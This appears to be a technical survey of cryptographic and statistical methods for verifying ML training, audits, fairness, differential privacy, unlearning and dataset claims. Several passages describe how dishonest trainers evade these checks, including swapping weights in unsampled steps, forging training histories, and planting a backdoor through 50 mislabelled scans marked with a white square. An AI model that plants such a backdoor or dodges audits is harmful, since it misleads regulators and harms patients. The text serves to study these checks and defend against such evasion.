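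Changing the hardware makes training harder to reproduce. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) shows that two types of graphics processor can produce different weights from the same seed and data order. The verifier therefore has to tolerate small differences, and later researchers exploited this tolerance to forge training records that the 2021 scheme accepted.

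Srivastava and colleagues remove the differences between machines by having the trainer compute with extra precision, round the results and record how it rounded the close cases. If one machine gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. With the trainer's record, the auditor can round the same way and continue from the same number. If the trainer and auditor still disagree at the end, they can compare checkpoint hashes to find where they first diverged. Each comparison halves the interval they have to search, so they need only about 20 comparisons for a million steps.

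*SciCheck* (2026) applies the method to published research. After each pass through the data, the scientist publishes the root of a hash tree of the checkpoints. Random numbers generated afterwards, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain, determine which segments another scientist will re-run. The first scientist saves storage by keeping only the checkpoints for those segments. The re-run passes if the distance between its final weights and the committed ones is small relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. A fixed tolerance could be larger than the whole movement late in training, when the weights change slowly.

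All these methods check only a sample, which is risky because a cheater can train honestly, swap in another model's weights in a single step, and then continue honestly. If the run has a million steps and the auditor re-runs 459 of them, the auditor has about one chance in 2,200 of picking the false step. The auditor can also re-run the steps in which the weights moved furthest, since a swap would usually move them far. The cheater would then have to spread the swap over many smaller false steps. If it used 10,000, or 1 per cent of the run, a sample of 459 steps would very probably include one.

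Liu and Sharma try to make false steps easier to detect by fingerprinting the weights at every step. The system projects each weight matrix onto a fixed set of vectors, hashes the results and adds the hash to a signed record. A verifier can ask for random steps to be replayed. Because the vectors are fixed, a cheater could look for a change that leaves the projections the same, but Liu and Sharma prove that such a change must alter more than a few weights. With 100 projection vectors, it must alter at least 101 weights in some row of the matrix, which makes a replay more likely to reveal it.

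This made training a language model with 2 billion parameters at most 19 per cent slower and increased memory use by at most 11 per cent. The record also lets others check whether the trainer used a particular text.

The weak point is the program that signs the record, because it runs on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma assume in their proofs that a cryptographically secure method protects it. In the fast version, they instead disguise the program's code and assume that the trainer cannot copy, change or imitate it. A determined company with full control of the machine might well do so, so the fast version seems better suited to research leaderboards than to regulation.

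### Frontier training runs

The EU's AI Act uses the amount of computation in training, with a threshold of about 10^25 operations, to help determine which models count as a systemic risk. Regulators rely on developers' own figures. In June 2026, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) proposed a way to check such claims without revealing the model's data, weights or architecture.

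Before training, the developer commits to the dataset, the initial weights and a private description of the training procedure. During training, the developer's processors hash a selection of intermediate results from every layer at every step. Devices on the network cables also hash the data passing between machines, which provides independent evidence that the training took place. Without this evidence, the developer could commit to results from an invented run. The developer then gives three types of proof.

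- Genesis proof. The auditor picks random records from the committed dataset. The developer runs one training step on them from the initial weights and proves that the step followed the committed procedure.
- Step proofs. During or after the run, the auditor picks a step and some random entries in its intermediate results. The developer repeats the step from stored weights and proves that those entries are correct.
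- Ex-ante attestations. The developer commits to limits in advance, for example on the total computation. Each step proof updates a running total and shows that it is still within the limit.

The proofs check the floating-point arithmetic that the processors performed, including the rounding. The usual shortcuts for checking matrix products need exact arithmetic, so they can't be used here. Proving every entry of one matrix product in Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, would take about 5 × 10^13 constraints, or basic equations, and nearly 14 hours at the speed the paper assumes for a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors. The auditor therefore checks only 4,605 random entries. Proving the arithmetic for these entries takes about seven seconds. If at least 1 per cent of the product's entries are wrong, the check misses them with probability at most 10^−20, but it would almost certainly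 miss a single wrong entry.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the system would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of a training run that size. Forcing the processors to give exactly reproducible results would add 1.6 to 8.2 per cent, and the hashing 0.5 to 1.5 per cent. Storing the weights of the latest 100 steps would take 81 terabytes, which is little for a large data centre. The total excludes the proofs themselves, which they estimate at a fraction of a per cent of the training budget.

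Other estimates are far higher. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Baker and colleagues that put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs of training at about 500,000 times. At that rate, a developer that spent 1 per cent of its training budget on proofs could prove one fifty-millionth of the computation, less than one step of a million-step run. Xia and colleagues' figure of about 1,000 times for fine-tuning is lower, but it covers one step of a simpler kind of training.

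Much of the gap between 500,000 times and 10 per cent comes from sampling, because the June proposal would leave nearly all of the computation unproved. Sampling is a reasonable way to check the size of a training run, since a developer could not understate it much without falsifying a large part of the record. It is less effective against a developer that changes the weights in one unsampled step, although the network records might reveal the change.

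The estimate of 2 to 10 per cent is also uncertain because nobody has built the system. The figures for reproducible training come from a model with 7 billion parameters on eight processors. Training larger models often requires splitting single matrix products between processors, and current software for doing this reproducibly cuts communication speed by 64 to 89 per cent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose new software to avoid this slowdown, and do not include the slowdown in the total.

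They expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. Researchers would first have to make progress on thirteen open problems, including faster reproducible training, matching the network traffic to the developer's commitments, and telling cheating apart from hardware faults. A run the size of Llama 3.1's would probably contain hundreds of undetected hardware errors, any of which could look like a deliberate change.

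The riskiest problem is proving the backward pass in native floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has done even for a language model with a million parameters. If this is infeasible, the protocol will need a new design. The 36 months therefore look optimistic, though proofs of inference improved so quickly in 2026 that older estimates of the overhead may be too high.

The proposal's first version would cover only the initial training of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many leading models are mixtures of experts, and developers usually train them further with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores for its own answers. The proposal leaves mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning and training runs spread over several data centres to later extensions.

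## Proving properties of a dataset or of the population behind it

A proof of training links a model to a committed dataset without revealing the dataset's contents. Regulators and patients often want to know more, such as whether at most 2 per cent of the scans are duplicates, or whether the model misses tumours equally often in men and women.

A hospital can make a claim about the records it committed to or about the population they came from. If the model fails on 30 of 1,000 committed records, its error rate on those records is exactly 3 per cent, and the hospital can prove this like any other computation. The error rate among all the country's patients could still be 20 per cent if the hospital picked records that the model handles well. To check a claim about all patients, the verifier needs a sample of them that it has reason to believe is random.

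### Audits of committed records

The simplest audit is a count, such as the number of women in a hospital's dataset. The hospital makes a Pedersen commitment to a 1 for each woman and a 0 for each man, and proves that every entry is 0 or 1. Multiplying the commitments gives a commitment to the number of women, and the hospital then proves that this number is at least 40 per cent of the total.

To count duplicates, the hospital also commits to a sorted copy of the records, which puts duplicates next to each other. It first proves that the copy contains the same records as the original. For example, if the records are 5, 2, 5 and 9, the sorted copy is 2, 5, 5, 9. The verifier picks a random number, say 20. Subtracting each record from 20 and multiplying the results gives 15 · 18 · 15 · 11 for the original and 18 · 15 · 15 · 11 for the copy, and both equal 44,550. If the hospital had replaced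 one 5 in the copy with a 6, the copy's product would be 41,580. The hospital then proves that the copy is in order and that only one pair of adjacent records is equal. This method finds only exact copies, so a scan with one changed pixel would count as a new record.

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built ZkAudit, a general system for auditing private training data and models. A company publishes commitments to its training records and finished weights, along with a proof that training on those records produced those weights. An auditor can then send any function of the data and weights, and the company returns the result with a proof that it is correct. The company can refuse, for instance if the function would output the training data.

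The table shows what four audits cost at cloud-computing prices.

| Audit | What the company proves | Test data | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship | How highly a recommender ranks an item compared with a random sample of others | Film ratings | $0.42 for accuracy within 5 percentage points, $10.59 for 1 point |
| Copyright | No training image closely resembles the copyright holder's image | 1,020 photos of flowers | $108 |
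| Demographics | Summary figures for the groups in the data | The same photos | $108 |
| Counterfactual | How recommendations change if the inputs or training settings change | Film ratings | $8,456 |

The counterfactual audit is expensive because the company has to train the model twice and prove both runs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that it still costs only 0.07 per cent as much as the average financial audit at a large American company. The copyright audit would be harder to scale up, because at about 10 cents per image, checking a billion images would cost $100 million.

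ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture, and its audits cover only the committed training set. Companies usually select and clean raw records before training, and *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* found in 2025 that no existing pipeline made this step fully verifiable.

Some audits also depend on answers that the data holder cannot compute. For example, a hospital's claim that at most 2 per cent of its scans have a wrong label depends on a radiologist's judgement. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no general zero-knowledge method exists for claims that depend on outside answers, even if the verifier does much more computation. A verifier can confirm the radiologist's answer only by asking about the scan, which requires seeing it. If the radiologist signs each answer, the hospital can instead prove in zero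 knowledge that it holds valid signatures on the answers it used.

### A fairness audit of a deployed model

A bank can prove that its loan model treats men and women alike on a committed dataset, then use a different model for its customers. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) describes an audit that covers the decisions customers receive.

1. Certify. The bank commits to its model and to a calibration dataset of its choice. It proves that the gap between the groups' approval rates on this dataset is below a public limit.
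2. Answer. Each customer sends a signed application and receives a signed decision. The customer also sends the auditor a hash of the application, the decision and some random bits.
3. Audit. The bank commits to all the applications and decisions, and proves that the gap is below the limit for these too. The auditor's random choices then select an equal number of applications from each group. For each one, the bank proves that the committed model made the decision and that the record matches the customer's hash.

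Suppose the bank approved 60 of 100 women and 104 of 200 men. The rates are 60 and 52 per cent, so the gap is 8 percentage points. To prove that the gap is at most 10 points without dividing hidden numbers, the bank multiplies both sides of the inequality by 100 · 200. It then shows that 60 · 200 − 104 · 100, which is 1,600, is between −2,000 and 2,000.

The number of random checks needed does not depend on the number of customers. To change the measured gap by 1 percentage point, the bank must change at least one group's approval rate by at least half a point, so at least 0.5 per cent of that group's recorded decisions must be false. If the auditor checks k random applications from each group, the bank escapes detection with probability at most 0.995^k, which is about 5 in a billion for k = 3,800. With the same number of checks, a change of a quarter of a point in the gap would escape detection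 with probability up to 0.9 per cent.

Customers wait about a quarter of a second for their authenticated answers. The audit of a logistic regression model on 7,600 applications took about 83 minutes on a laptop. *FairZK* (2025) reports fairness proofs 96 to 161 times as fast as OATH's in the cases it compared, with both running on the same proof software.

Since customers supply the test data, the bank gains little by picking a flattering calibration dataset. But Franzese and colleagues assume that the bank cannot create fake customers and that customers tell the truth. A bank that could create fake customers could add enough approvals to close the gap, and every random check would pass because the committed model had made those decisions.

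Equal approval rates are only one definition of fairness. OATH can compare the groups' error rates instead, but this requires knowing which decisions were correct. A bank finds out only later whether the people it approved repay their loans, and it may never find out whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

### Proving that noise was random

A company may also claim that its model is differentially private, meaning it reveals little about any one training record. Training methods do this by adding random noise. More noise protects patients better but makes the model less accurate, so the company has a reason to add too little.

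An auditor cannot tell from the noise's value whether it was drawn honestly, because an honest draw could produce any value, including 0. Testing the training service from outside is not enough either. Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* that, if secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest service can pass every such test and still reveal the dataset to anyone who holds a secret key.

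The company and the verifier can instead draw the noise together, as clients and servers do for local differential privacy. In a simple version, they produce a random number from 0 to 15, and a public table converts it into noise:

| Random number | 0 | 1–4 | 5–10 | 11–14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The company commits to a number, say 9, and the verifier replies with another, say 12. Their sum is 21, or 5 modulo 16, which the table maps to noise of 0. The company commits to the 0 and proves that it added the numbers and used the table correctly. The verifier never learns the 9, so it cannot work out the noise and subtract it from the result. Anyone can then multiply the commitments to the weights and the noise to get commitments to the noisy weights. Bell and colleagues use the same principle with a much finer, bell-shaped distribution.

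The usual private training method adds noise at every step, so the proof must cover every step. Bell and colleagues designed a method that needs fewer checks. It divides the dataset into batches containing a half, a quarter, an eighth of the records, and so on, and handles each batch as follows.

1. The company finds weights that minimise the error on the batch plus a penalty for moving away from the previous weights.
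2. It proves that the gradient at these weights is close to zero.
3. It adds jointly drawn noise to the weights and continues with the next batch.

Adding a penalty like this, called regularisation, limits how far any one record can shift the weights, so a small amount of noise is enough to hide the record's effect. The number of steps the company took to find the weights does not matter, as in Tan and colleagues' proof that a model is near the optimum. The verifier checks one gradient per record, and the company can train on ordinary, uncommitted data.

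Bell and colleagues tested the method on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, with a logistic regression model that decides whether a digit is zero. The proof took about three hours on a laptop and covered 60,000 gradients and about 12,500 noise values. An earlier method took about 100 hours to check 225,280 gradients for the same images. The new method would take about 12 hours for that many gradients, so most of the improvement probably comes from faster noise proofs and differences in hardware and software.

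The method works only for convex problems, so a company could use it to train the last layer of a neural network but not the whole network. The protocol can produce a record that anyone can check if a trusted public source supplies the verifier's randomness. The tested software does not yet produce such a record, so it convinces only a verifier who takes part in the protocol.

The privacy guarantee applies to one record. If a patient has five scans in the dataset, the privacy loss ε can be five times as large for that patient. The company should therefore also prove that no patient appears more than once.

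### When the prover knows the test data

Companies often report a model's score on a public test set. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how to prove such a score while keeping the model's weights secret. For a small model that reads handwritten digits, the proofs for the whole test set took up less than 100 megabytes.

A valid proof of the score can still mislead, because a company that knows the test records in advance can produce a model that does well on them and badly on other data. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed that a model with a certified accuracy of over 99 per cent on the audit data could be less than 30 per cent accurate on fresh records from the same population. Requiring a proof of training does not prevent this if the company also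 chooses the training data. Confidential-PROFITT, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that proves a decision tree was trained under fairness rules, has the same weakness.

Luck and colleagues examined nine published systems and found that six were at least partly vulnerable. Some of the six suggest using public test data or do not specify when the company first sees the test data. The cryptography in these systems works as intended, but it covers only a fixed set of records.

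The company can solve this by committing to its model before it sees the test data, as in zkLLMPoT. If the auditor also draws the test records at random from the population, the proved score supports a claim about that population.

Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5 per cent and allows a margin of 2 percentage points for chance. It accepts the model if the measured error is at most 7 per cent. The probability that the measured error differs from the true error by more than the margin is at most

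2e^(−2nδ²),

where n is the number of test records and δ is the margin, here 0.02. With 10,000 records, this is less than one in a thousand. A model with a true error of 5 per cent or less therefore almost always passes, and one with a true error above 9 per cent almost always fails. A margin of 1 percentage point requires 40,000 records. These numbers do not depend on the size of the model or the population.

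The auditor can also commit to its test set before the company commits to the model, and reveal the test set afterwards. This prevents the auditor from choosing records that it knows the model gets wrong.

The auditor needs new records for each audit, because the company has seen the old ones. This could be expensive in medicine, where experts may have to label 10,000 scans each time. OATH avoids the expense by using customers' applications, but it can find a problem only after the model has started making decisions.

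### When a population has many kinds of record

A few thousand records are enough to estimate one error rate, but some properties of a population require far more. For example, a buyer of medical data may want to know how many of a million possible combinations of symptoms occur. Most combinations are rare, so even a large sample will miss many of them.

In 2018, Alessandro Chiesa and Tom Gur began to study whether an untrusted prover who knows the whole population could reduce the number of samples the verifier needs. In 2022, Tal Herman and Guy Rothblum proved that such a prover can help check properties that do not depend on what the kinds of record are called, such as how many kinds occur or how evenly the records are spread among them. If there are N possible kinds, checking several basic properties of this sort takes roughly N samples without a prover and √N with one, ignoring logarithmic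 factors (restated in Du, Tankala and colleagues, *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties*, 2026). For a million kinds, the prover reduces the number of samples from roughly a million to roughly a thousand.

Chiesa and Gur also showed that, for a claim that all N kinds are equally common, a prover cannot reduce the number of samples the verifier needs below about √N. The verifier already knows what such a population looks like, so it could generate an honest prover's messages itself. It therefore has to look for repeated kinds in its samples. If a million kinds are equally common, 100 samples contain a repeat only about 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent if only half the kinds occur. With 3,000 samples, the expected numbers of matching pairs are 4.5 and 9, which are easier to tell apart.

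The opposite claim, that the data is unusual, is much easier to check. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verification of Statistical Properties* that data sellers usually want to show this, since nobody would pay for data they could easily generate.

1. The buyer secretly flips a coin. For heads, it draws a record from the seller's population, and for tails, from a public reference population.
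2. It sends the record to the seller without revealing the coin flip.
3. The seller guesses which population the record came from.

Suppose four types of scan each make up 25 per cent of the reference population. The seller says that its own population is 70 per cent type A and 10 per cent each of the other three. If this is true, the seller can guess "mine" when the record is type A and "reference" otherwise. It is then right 70 per cent of the time after heads and 75 per cent after tails, or 72.5 per cent overall. If its population is the same as the reference, the record contains no information about the coin flip, so no strategy is right more than half the time.

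After 100 rounds, the buyer can accept the claim if the seller was right at least 62 times. An honest seller fails this test about 1 per cent of the time, and a seller whose population is no different from the reference passes it about 1 per cent of the time. 100 rounds would still be enough with a million types of scan, as long as the two populations differed by the same amount.

A seller that guesses correctly proves that it can tell two populations apart. The same test cannot show that the populations are alike, because a seller could guess badly on purpose.

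The test works only if the coin flips and the buyer's samples stay secret. If the seller supplied the samples and could recognise them, it would guess correctly every time. Canonne and colleagues suggest that the seller could provide the few samples needed through a secure commitment made in advance, but it must not learn which records the buyer received.

Sending a record to the seller may also violate a patient's privacy. The verifier can avoid this by sending only random bits unrelated to its samples, but for the properties Herman and Rothblum studied, the best known such method needs about N^(2/3) samples for N kinds, or 10,000 for a million kinds. Du and colleagues examined whether the verifier could instead protect its samples with differential privacy. They found that if the protection is strong, secret coin flips no longer help in protocols with one message in each direction. For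 a thousand samples, the protection is strong enough to have this effect when ε is around 0.03 or lower.

### Checking what someone else has learned

A hospital that buys a diagnostic rule can measure the rule's error on new labelled scans. If the error is 10 per cent, the hospital still doesn't know whether another rule of the same type would have an error of only 3 per cent. Finding the best rule of that type usually takes many more labelled scans than testing one rule.

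Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff began studying this problem in 2021 under the name PAC verification. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard mathematical model of learning. An untrusted prover helps the verifier find a rule that is almost as good as the best one in a given family. If the prover cheats, the verifier should reject the result with high probability. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) describes the goal as using fewer labelled samples than the verifier would need to learn the rule alone.

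*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) gives protocols for certain families of Boolean functions, which turn a list of yes-or-no inputs into a yes or a no. These functions are far simpler than a neural network that reads brain scans. A hospital choosing between such networks can have each company commit to its model and then test them all on the same fresh scans. This identifies the best of the submitted models, but a better one may exist.

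## What a valid proof does not show about the data

All the proofs described so far start from a commitment, and a party can commit to any data. Suppose a clinic wants to sell a model that predicts how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. It has never given anyone the drug, so it invents records for 1,000 patients, in which a dose of 1 lowers blood pressure by 3 points, a dose of 2 by 6, and so on. The model has one weight, w, and predicts a fall of wx for a dose of x. The clinic then takes four steps.

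1. Commit. It puts the invented records into a hash tree and publishes the root.
2. Train. For the records (1, 3) and (2, 6), the gradient of the total error is 5w − 15, which is zero at w = 3. The other records lead to the same weight. The clinic commits to w = 3 and proves that this is the best model for the committed records.
3. Audit. It proves that no record appears twice, that half the patients are women, and that the model's error on the records is zero.
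4. Answer. A doctor asks about a dose of 2, and the clinic proves that the committed model predicts a fall of 6 points.

Every proof is valid because every claim is true of the committed numbers. But if the drug really lowers blood pressure by 1 point per unit, the doctor's patient gets a third of the predicted effect. The clinic even looks better than an honest competitor, whose model always has some error because real patients respond differently to the same dose.

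The formal definitions allow this. Melissaris and colleagues define a proof of training as sound if any prover with a valid proof must know a dataset from which the training algorithm produces the committed model. The clinic knows such a dataset. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes that the committed data are already authenticated and leaves forged datasets out of its threat model. It describes this as consistent with existing work on proofs of training.

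The evidence has to come from outside the clinic, either from new test patients or from signatures by people and devices the clinic does not control. Asking the clinic for its original files would not help, since it can invent those too.

### What can go wrong with genuine records

Suppose a clinic gives a drug to 100 real patients, and an independent laboratory measures and signs each result. 60 patients improve and 40 do not. The clinic commits only to the 60 records of improvement and proves that each has a valid signature. A buyer who checks the proof may conclude that the drug works for everyone, because the proof does not show that the clinic left out 40 records.

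The laboratory can make it harder for the clinic to leave out results by numbering them and signing each number along with its result. If the laboratory also publishes the total, say 100, the clinic has to prove that it committed to numbers 1 to 100. The clinic could still avoid sending some patients to the laboratory. To prevent that, a regulator could require the clinic to commit to a list of patients before treatment starts, so that any missing results would be obvious.

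A complete set of signed records can still contain poisoned data. Suppose a hospital contributes 50 real scans that show tumours, labels them "clear", and adds a small white square to one corner of each. A model trained on them may learn that the square means "clear". Each scan has the right size, valid pixel values and a permitted label, and 50 scans among a million hardly affect any statistic. The hospital can therefore prove that its data passes checks on all of these properties, even though training on it may give the model a backdoor.

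In federated learning, a norm bound still allows the same kind of attack, so servers may also filter updates by direction. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that compares each update with the sum of all updates, drops those whose direction differs too much from the sum's, and takes a weighted average of the rest. The server then proves to the public that it followed this procedure. In tests against several poisoning attacks, the models lost less than 4 per cent of their accuracy on average.

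The proof shows that the server applied the filter correctly, but the filter may still have missed bad updates. Lesaignoux and colleagues note that modern attackers tune poisoned updates to pass common defences. Their proof therefore hides which updates the server rejected, and how many, so that attackers learn less about how close they can come to the threshold. The proof also keeps the updates hidden from the public, but the server sees them all.

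A rule can also fail to capture what its author wanted. A regulator may want a dataset without patients' names and express this as "the name field of every record is empty". A dataset can meet this rule even if the doctors' notes mention patients by name.

*AutoAssumption* (2026) uses a language model and Lean to find algorithms for machine-learning software. As with FlashProve's Lean proofs, a person has to confirm that the formal statement is the right one. Some goals have no adequate formal statement. A proof can show that an algorithm uses less memory, but the paper relies on benchmarks to assess the quality of a language model's answers.

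A practical precaution is to test the rule on deliberately bad datasets before building a proof system for it. The regulator in the example would have found the problem by testing the rule on a doctor's note that contained a name.

### Proving that a record was not used

A patient who objects to a model may want proof that the company did not train on their scan. Proving that it did is easier, because a company with a proof of training on a committed dataset can reveal the scan's path through the hash tree.

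To show that the scan is absent, the company has to rule out every position in the tree. Sorting the records makes this easier. If they are 2, 5, 5 and 9, the company can show that 7 is absent by revealing that 5 and 9 are neighbours, which takes only two paths and one earlier proof that the tree is sorted.

The hard part is showing that the tree contains everything that influenced the model. The proof of training must cover the whole run, including the origin of the initial weights. Even then, the company could train a first model on the patient's scan, use that model to label other scans, and train a second model only on those scans. The second dataset would not contain the patient's scan, even though the scan had influenced its labels.

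Liu and Sharma's signed training record can also support a claim that certain data was not used, but only if the trainer discloses its data and training procedure. If the trainer publishes only the model's weights, the record protects only against undeclared additions to the training data, such as test questions.

Statistical tests for whether a text was in a model's training data need no training record. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) gives a zero-knowledge proof for one such test. Texts that the model has trained on tend to contain fewer very unlikely tokens, so the prover calculates how unlikely each token of a text is under the model, adds up the scores of the least likely tokens, and compares the sum with a threshold. The verifier learns only whether the text passed the test. The proof guarantees that the prover did the calculation correctly, but a pass still shows only that the text was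 probably in the training data.

A negative result from existing tests means even less, because failing to detect a dataset is not evidence that the trainer left it out. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) points out this limit and introduces PRISM, a method that looks for positive evidence of non-use. PRISM worked on all the models and datasets in the paper, but it tests whole datasets, so it could support a hospital's complaint better than a complaint from a patient with one scan.

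### Forged training histories

A company may also claim to have removed a record after training, for example because a patient has withdrawn consent. The reliable way to do this is to retrain the model without the record, which can be very expensive. A dishonest company can instead keep the old model and falsify the account of how it was trained.

For example, in the single-weight model from the section on proofs of training, training on (2, 6) moves the weight from 0 to 1.2, and so does training on (3, 4). If the owner of (2, 6) asks the company to remove it, the company can replace it with (3, 4) in the training log. The checkpoints before and after the step stay the same, and an auditor who repeats the step with (3, 4) gets the recorded result.

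If the company used the record again later, it needs a different replacement for that step. At w = 1.2, training on (2, 6) gives 1.92, but training on (3, 4) gives 1.32. Training on (3, 6) also gives 1.92, so the company can use that record instead.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, studied this attack, which they call forging. It gets easier with large batches, because each training step then uses the average gradient of many records. If the gradient of a single random record has a total variance of σ², the average over b records differs from the overall mean by ε or more with probability at most

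σ² / (bε²).

With σ² = 1, ε = 0.1 and batches of 10,000 records, this bound is 1 per cent. Two independent batches are therefore both within 0.1 of the mean, and so within 0.2 of each other, at least 98 per cent of the time, even if they share no records. Thudi and colleagues prove that for any tolerance above zero, the probability that one dataset can stand in for another from the same population approaches 1 as the batches grow.

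They also tried the attack on a small network that reads handwritten digits. To remove an image from a batch, they drew many alternative batches from the remaining images and kept the one whose training step was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000, the resulting weights differed from the originals by about 10^−6. When they drew replacements from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images, the difference was still below 10^−4.

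Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither a finished model nor a log of its training can prove that a company did not use a particular data record. The company can make an auditable claim only about the procedure it followed.

### How far forging works in practice

*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) later found that current forgeries are often easy to detect. It measured how much results vary when an honest verifier repeats a training step. With standard 32-bit numbers, the largest difference was about 10^−6, and for the digit-reading network it was usually about 10^−8. By that standard, even the differences of 10^−6 that Thudi and colleagues achieved would look suspicious.

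With 32-bit numbers, forgeries that replaced a whole batch had errors at least 10,000 times as large as honest ones. Replacing one record was easier, but the results varied greatly between records and stages of training. The attack came closest to matching honest errors with bfloat16, a less precise number format that makes training faster. In that format, replacing one record in a batch of 100 sometimes produced an error no larger than an honest one.

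The verifier also has to choose the right tolerance. In an example from Suliman and colleagues, a verifier sees errors of 10^−8 on its own graphics processor and uses that as the limit. An honest run on another type of processor can differ by 10^−6 and would fail. Raising the limit to accept such runs also makes forgery easier.

Exact forgeries are harder. The single-weight model has many because each record only has to match one number. A real network has thousands or billions of weights, and the replacement records must also be valid, such as images with whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding such records may be infeasible even for simple models. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions that rule out a forgery of a training step, which an auditor can check efficiently at that step's checkpoint. The conditions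 held at every checkpoint sampled in the experiments. In a talk on this work, Teodora Baluta proposed using the test in court to settle disputes over copyrighted training data.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how rare suitable replacements are. Under certain assumptions about the model, the set of records that reproduce a given gradient to within ε has a volume of at most about

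ε^((d − r)/2),

where d is the number of values in a record and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. With ε = 0.01 and d − r = 20, this is 10^−20, ignoring constant factors. Dixit and colleagues argue that a forger would need very unusual records, which an auditor could find with statistical tests.

This argument is convincing when a forger designs a single artificial record, but weaker against the attack by Thudi and colleagues, which uses ordinary images from the same dataset and only changes how they are grouped into batches. Testing for odd-looking records would not reveal this attack, so the auditor would have to notice the size of the errors or the unusual choice of batches.

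A zero-knowledge proof of training with exact arithmetic has no error tolerance for a forger to exploit. But the company can train on the forged batches, publish the slightly different model that results, and truthfully prove how it trained that model. The removed record still influenced the result, because the company chose the batches to imitate that record's effect. Thudi and colleagues recognise that verifiable computation alone would not prevent this, and suggest restricting where the data may come from. Drawing the training seed jointly with the verifier would also stop the company from choosing the batches.

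*zkUnlearner* (2025) combines zero-knowledge proofs of unlearning with measures against forging, but leaves stronger defences to future work. No proof of this kind shows that the prover has deleted the old model. In *ZK-APEX* (2025), a user with a personalised copy of a provider's model applies an agreed change to remove unwanted content, then proves to the provider that the new model is the correct result, but could still keep a copy of the old one. The paper treats secure deletion as a separate problem that often requires trusted hardware.

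### When a claim depends on an outside answer

Chiesa and colleagues proved that no general zero-knowledge method exists for claims that depend on outside answers. For example, a drug company may want to prove to a partner that its secret molecule passes a set of safety tests without revealing the molecule's structure. The outside answer here is the result of a laboratory experiment. The partner could order the experiment itself, but it would need a sample, which would reveal the structure.

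Chiesa and colleagues represent the laboratory as an oracle, a black box that always gives the same answer to the same question. Both the prover and the verifier can consult it.

In this example, the proof uses a table of random bits with a row for each of eight possible molecules and a column for each of three tests. A 0 means the molecule passes the test, and a 1 means it fails. The prover claims that some molecule passes every test and keeps that molecule's name secret.

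| Molecule | Table without a winner | Table with a winner |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 001 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 010 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 011 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 100 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 101 | 0 1 0 | **0 0 0** |
| 110 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 |
| 111 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |

In general, there are m tests and 2^m molecules. Each molecule passes all the tests with probability 1/2^m, so for large m, the table has no winner about 37 per cent of the time. With 100 tests there are about 10^30 molecules, far too many to search for a winner.

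Now consider two runs of a supposed zero-knowledge protocol.

- True claim. The laboratory's results are those in the right-hand column. An honest prover knows that 101 passes every test and follows the protocol. The verifier should accept.
- False claim. The laboratory's results are those in the middle column, so no molecule passes every test. A cheating prover picks 101 at random and runs the honest prover's program. Whenever the program asks the laboratory about 101, the cheater supplies three passes instead of the real results. The verifier should reject.

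The prover sends the same messages in both runs, and the laboratory gives the same answers except about molecule 101. A verifier that never asks about 101 therefore makes the same decision in both runs and is wrong in one of them. To be reliable, the verifier must usually ask about 101 when the claim is true. It cannot guess that name among 10^30 possibilities, so it must have learned it from the honest prover's messages, which means the protocol has revealed the secret.

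This argument does not depend on the verifier's speed, so extra time does not help. The theorem also rules out a weaker form of privacy called witness hiding, which lets the verifier learn something about the secret but not work out a complete one.

A second prover does not help either. In a debate, two provers argue opposite sides before a verifier, and the method relies on one of them being honest. If both know the secret, the dishonest one can reveal it to the verifier. If only one knows it, the other prover and the verifier together act like the single verifier in the proof, so between them they must learn the secret.

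### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns a random oracle and a computation designed to be as difficult as possible. It shows that no method works in every case, but a particular claim may still have a zero-knowledge proof. Real laboratory results are not independent random bits, because similar molecules often behave similarly, and a protocol might use such patterns.

The source may also be small enough to copy. Suppose a hospital's claim depends on a public list of 10,000 dangerous drug combinations. The verifier can download the whole list, and the hospital can prove in zero knowledge that it looked up the right entries, so the verifier never has to ask about a particular patient's drugs. This cannot work for the table in the proof, which has too many rows to download.

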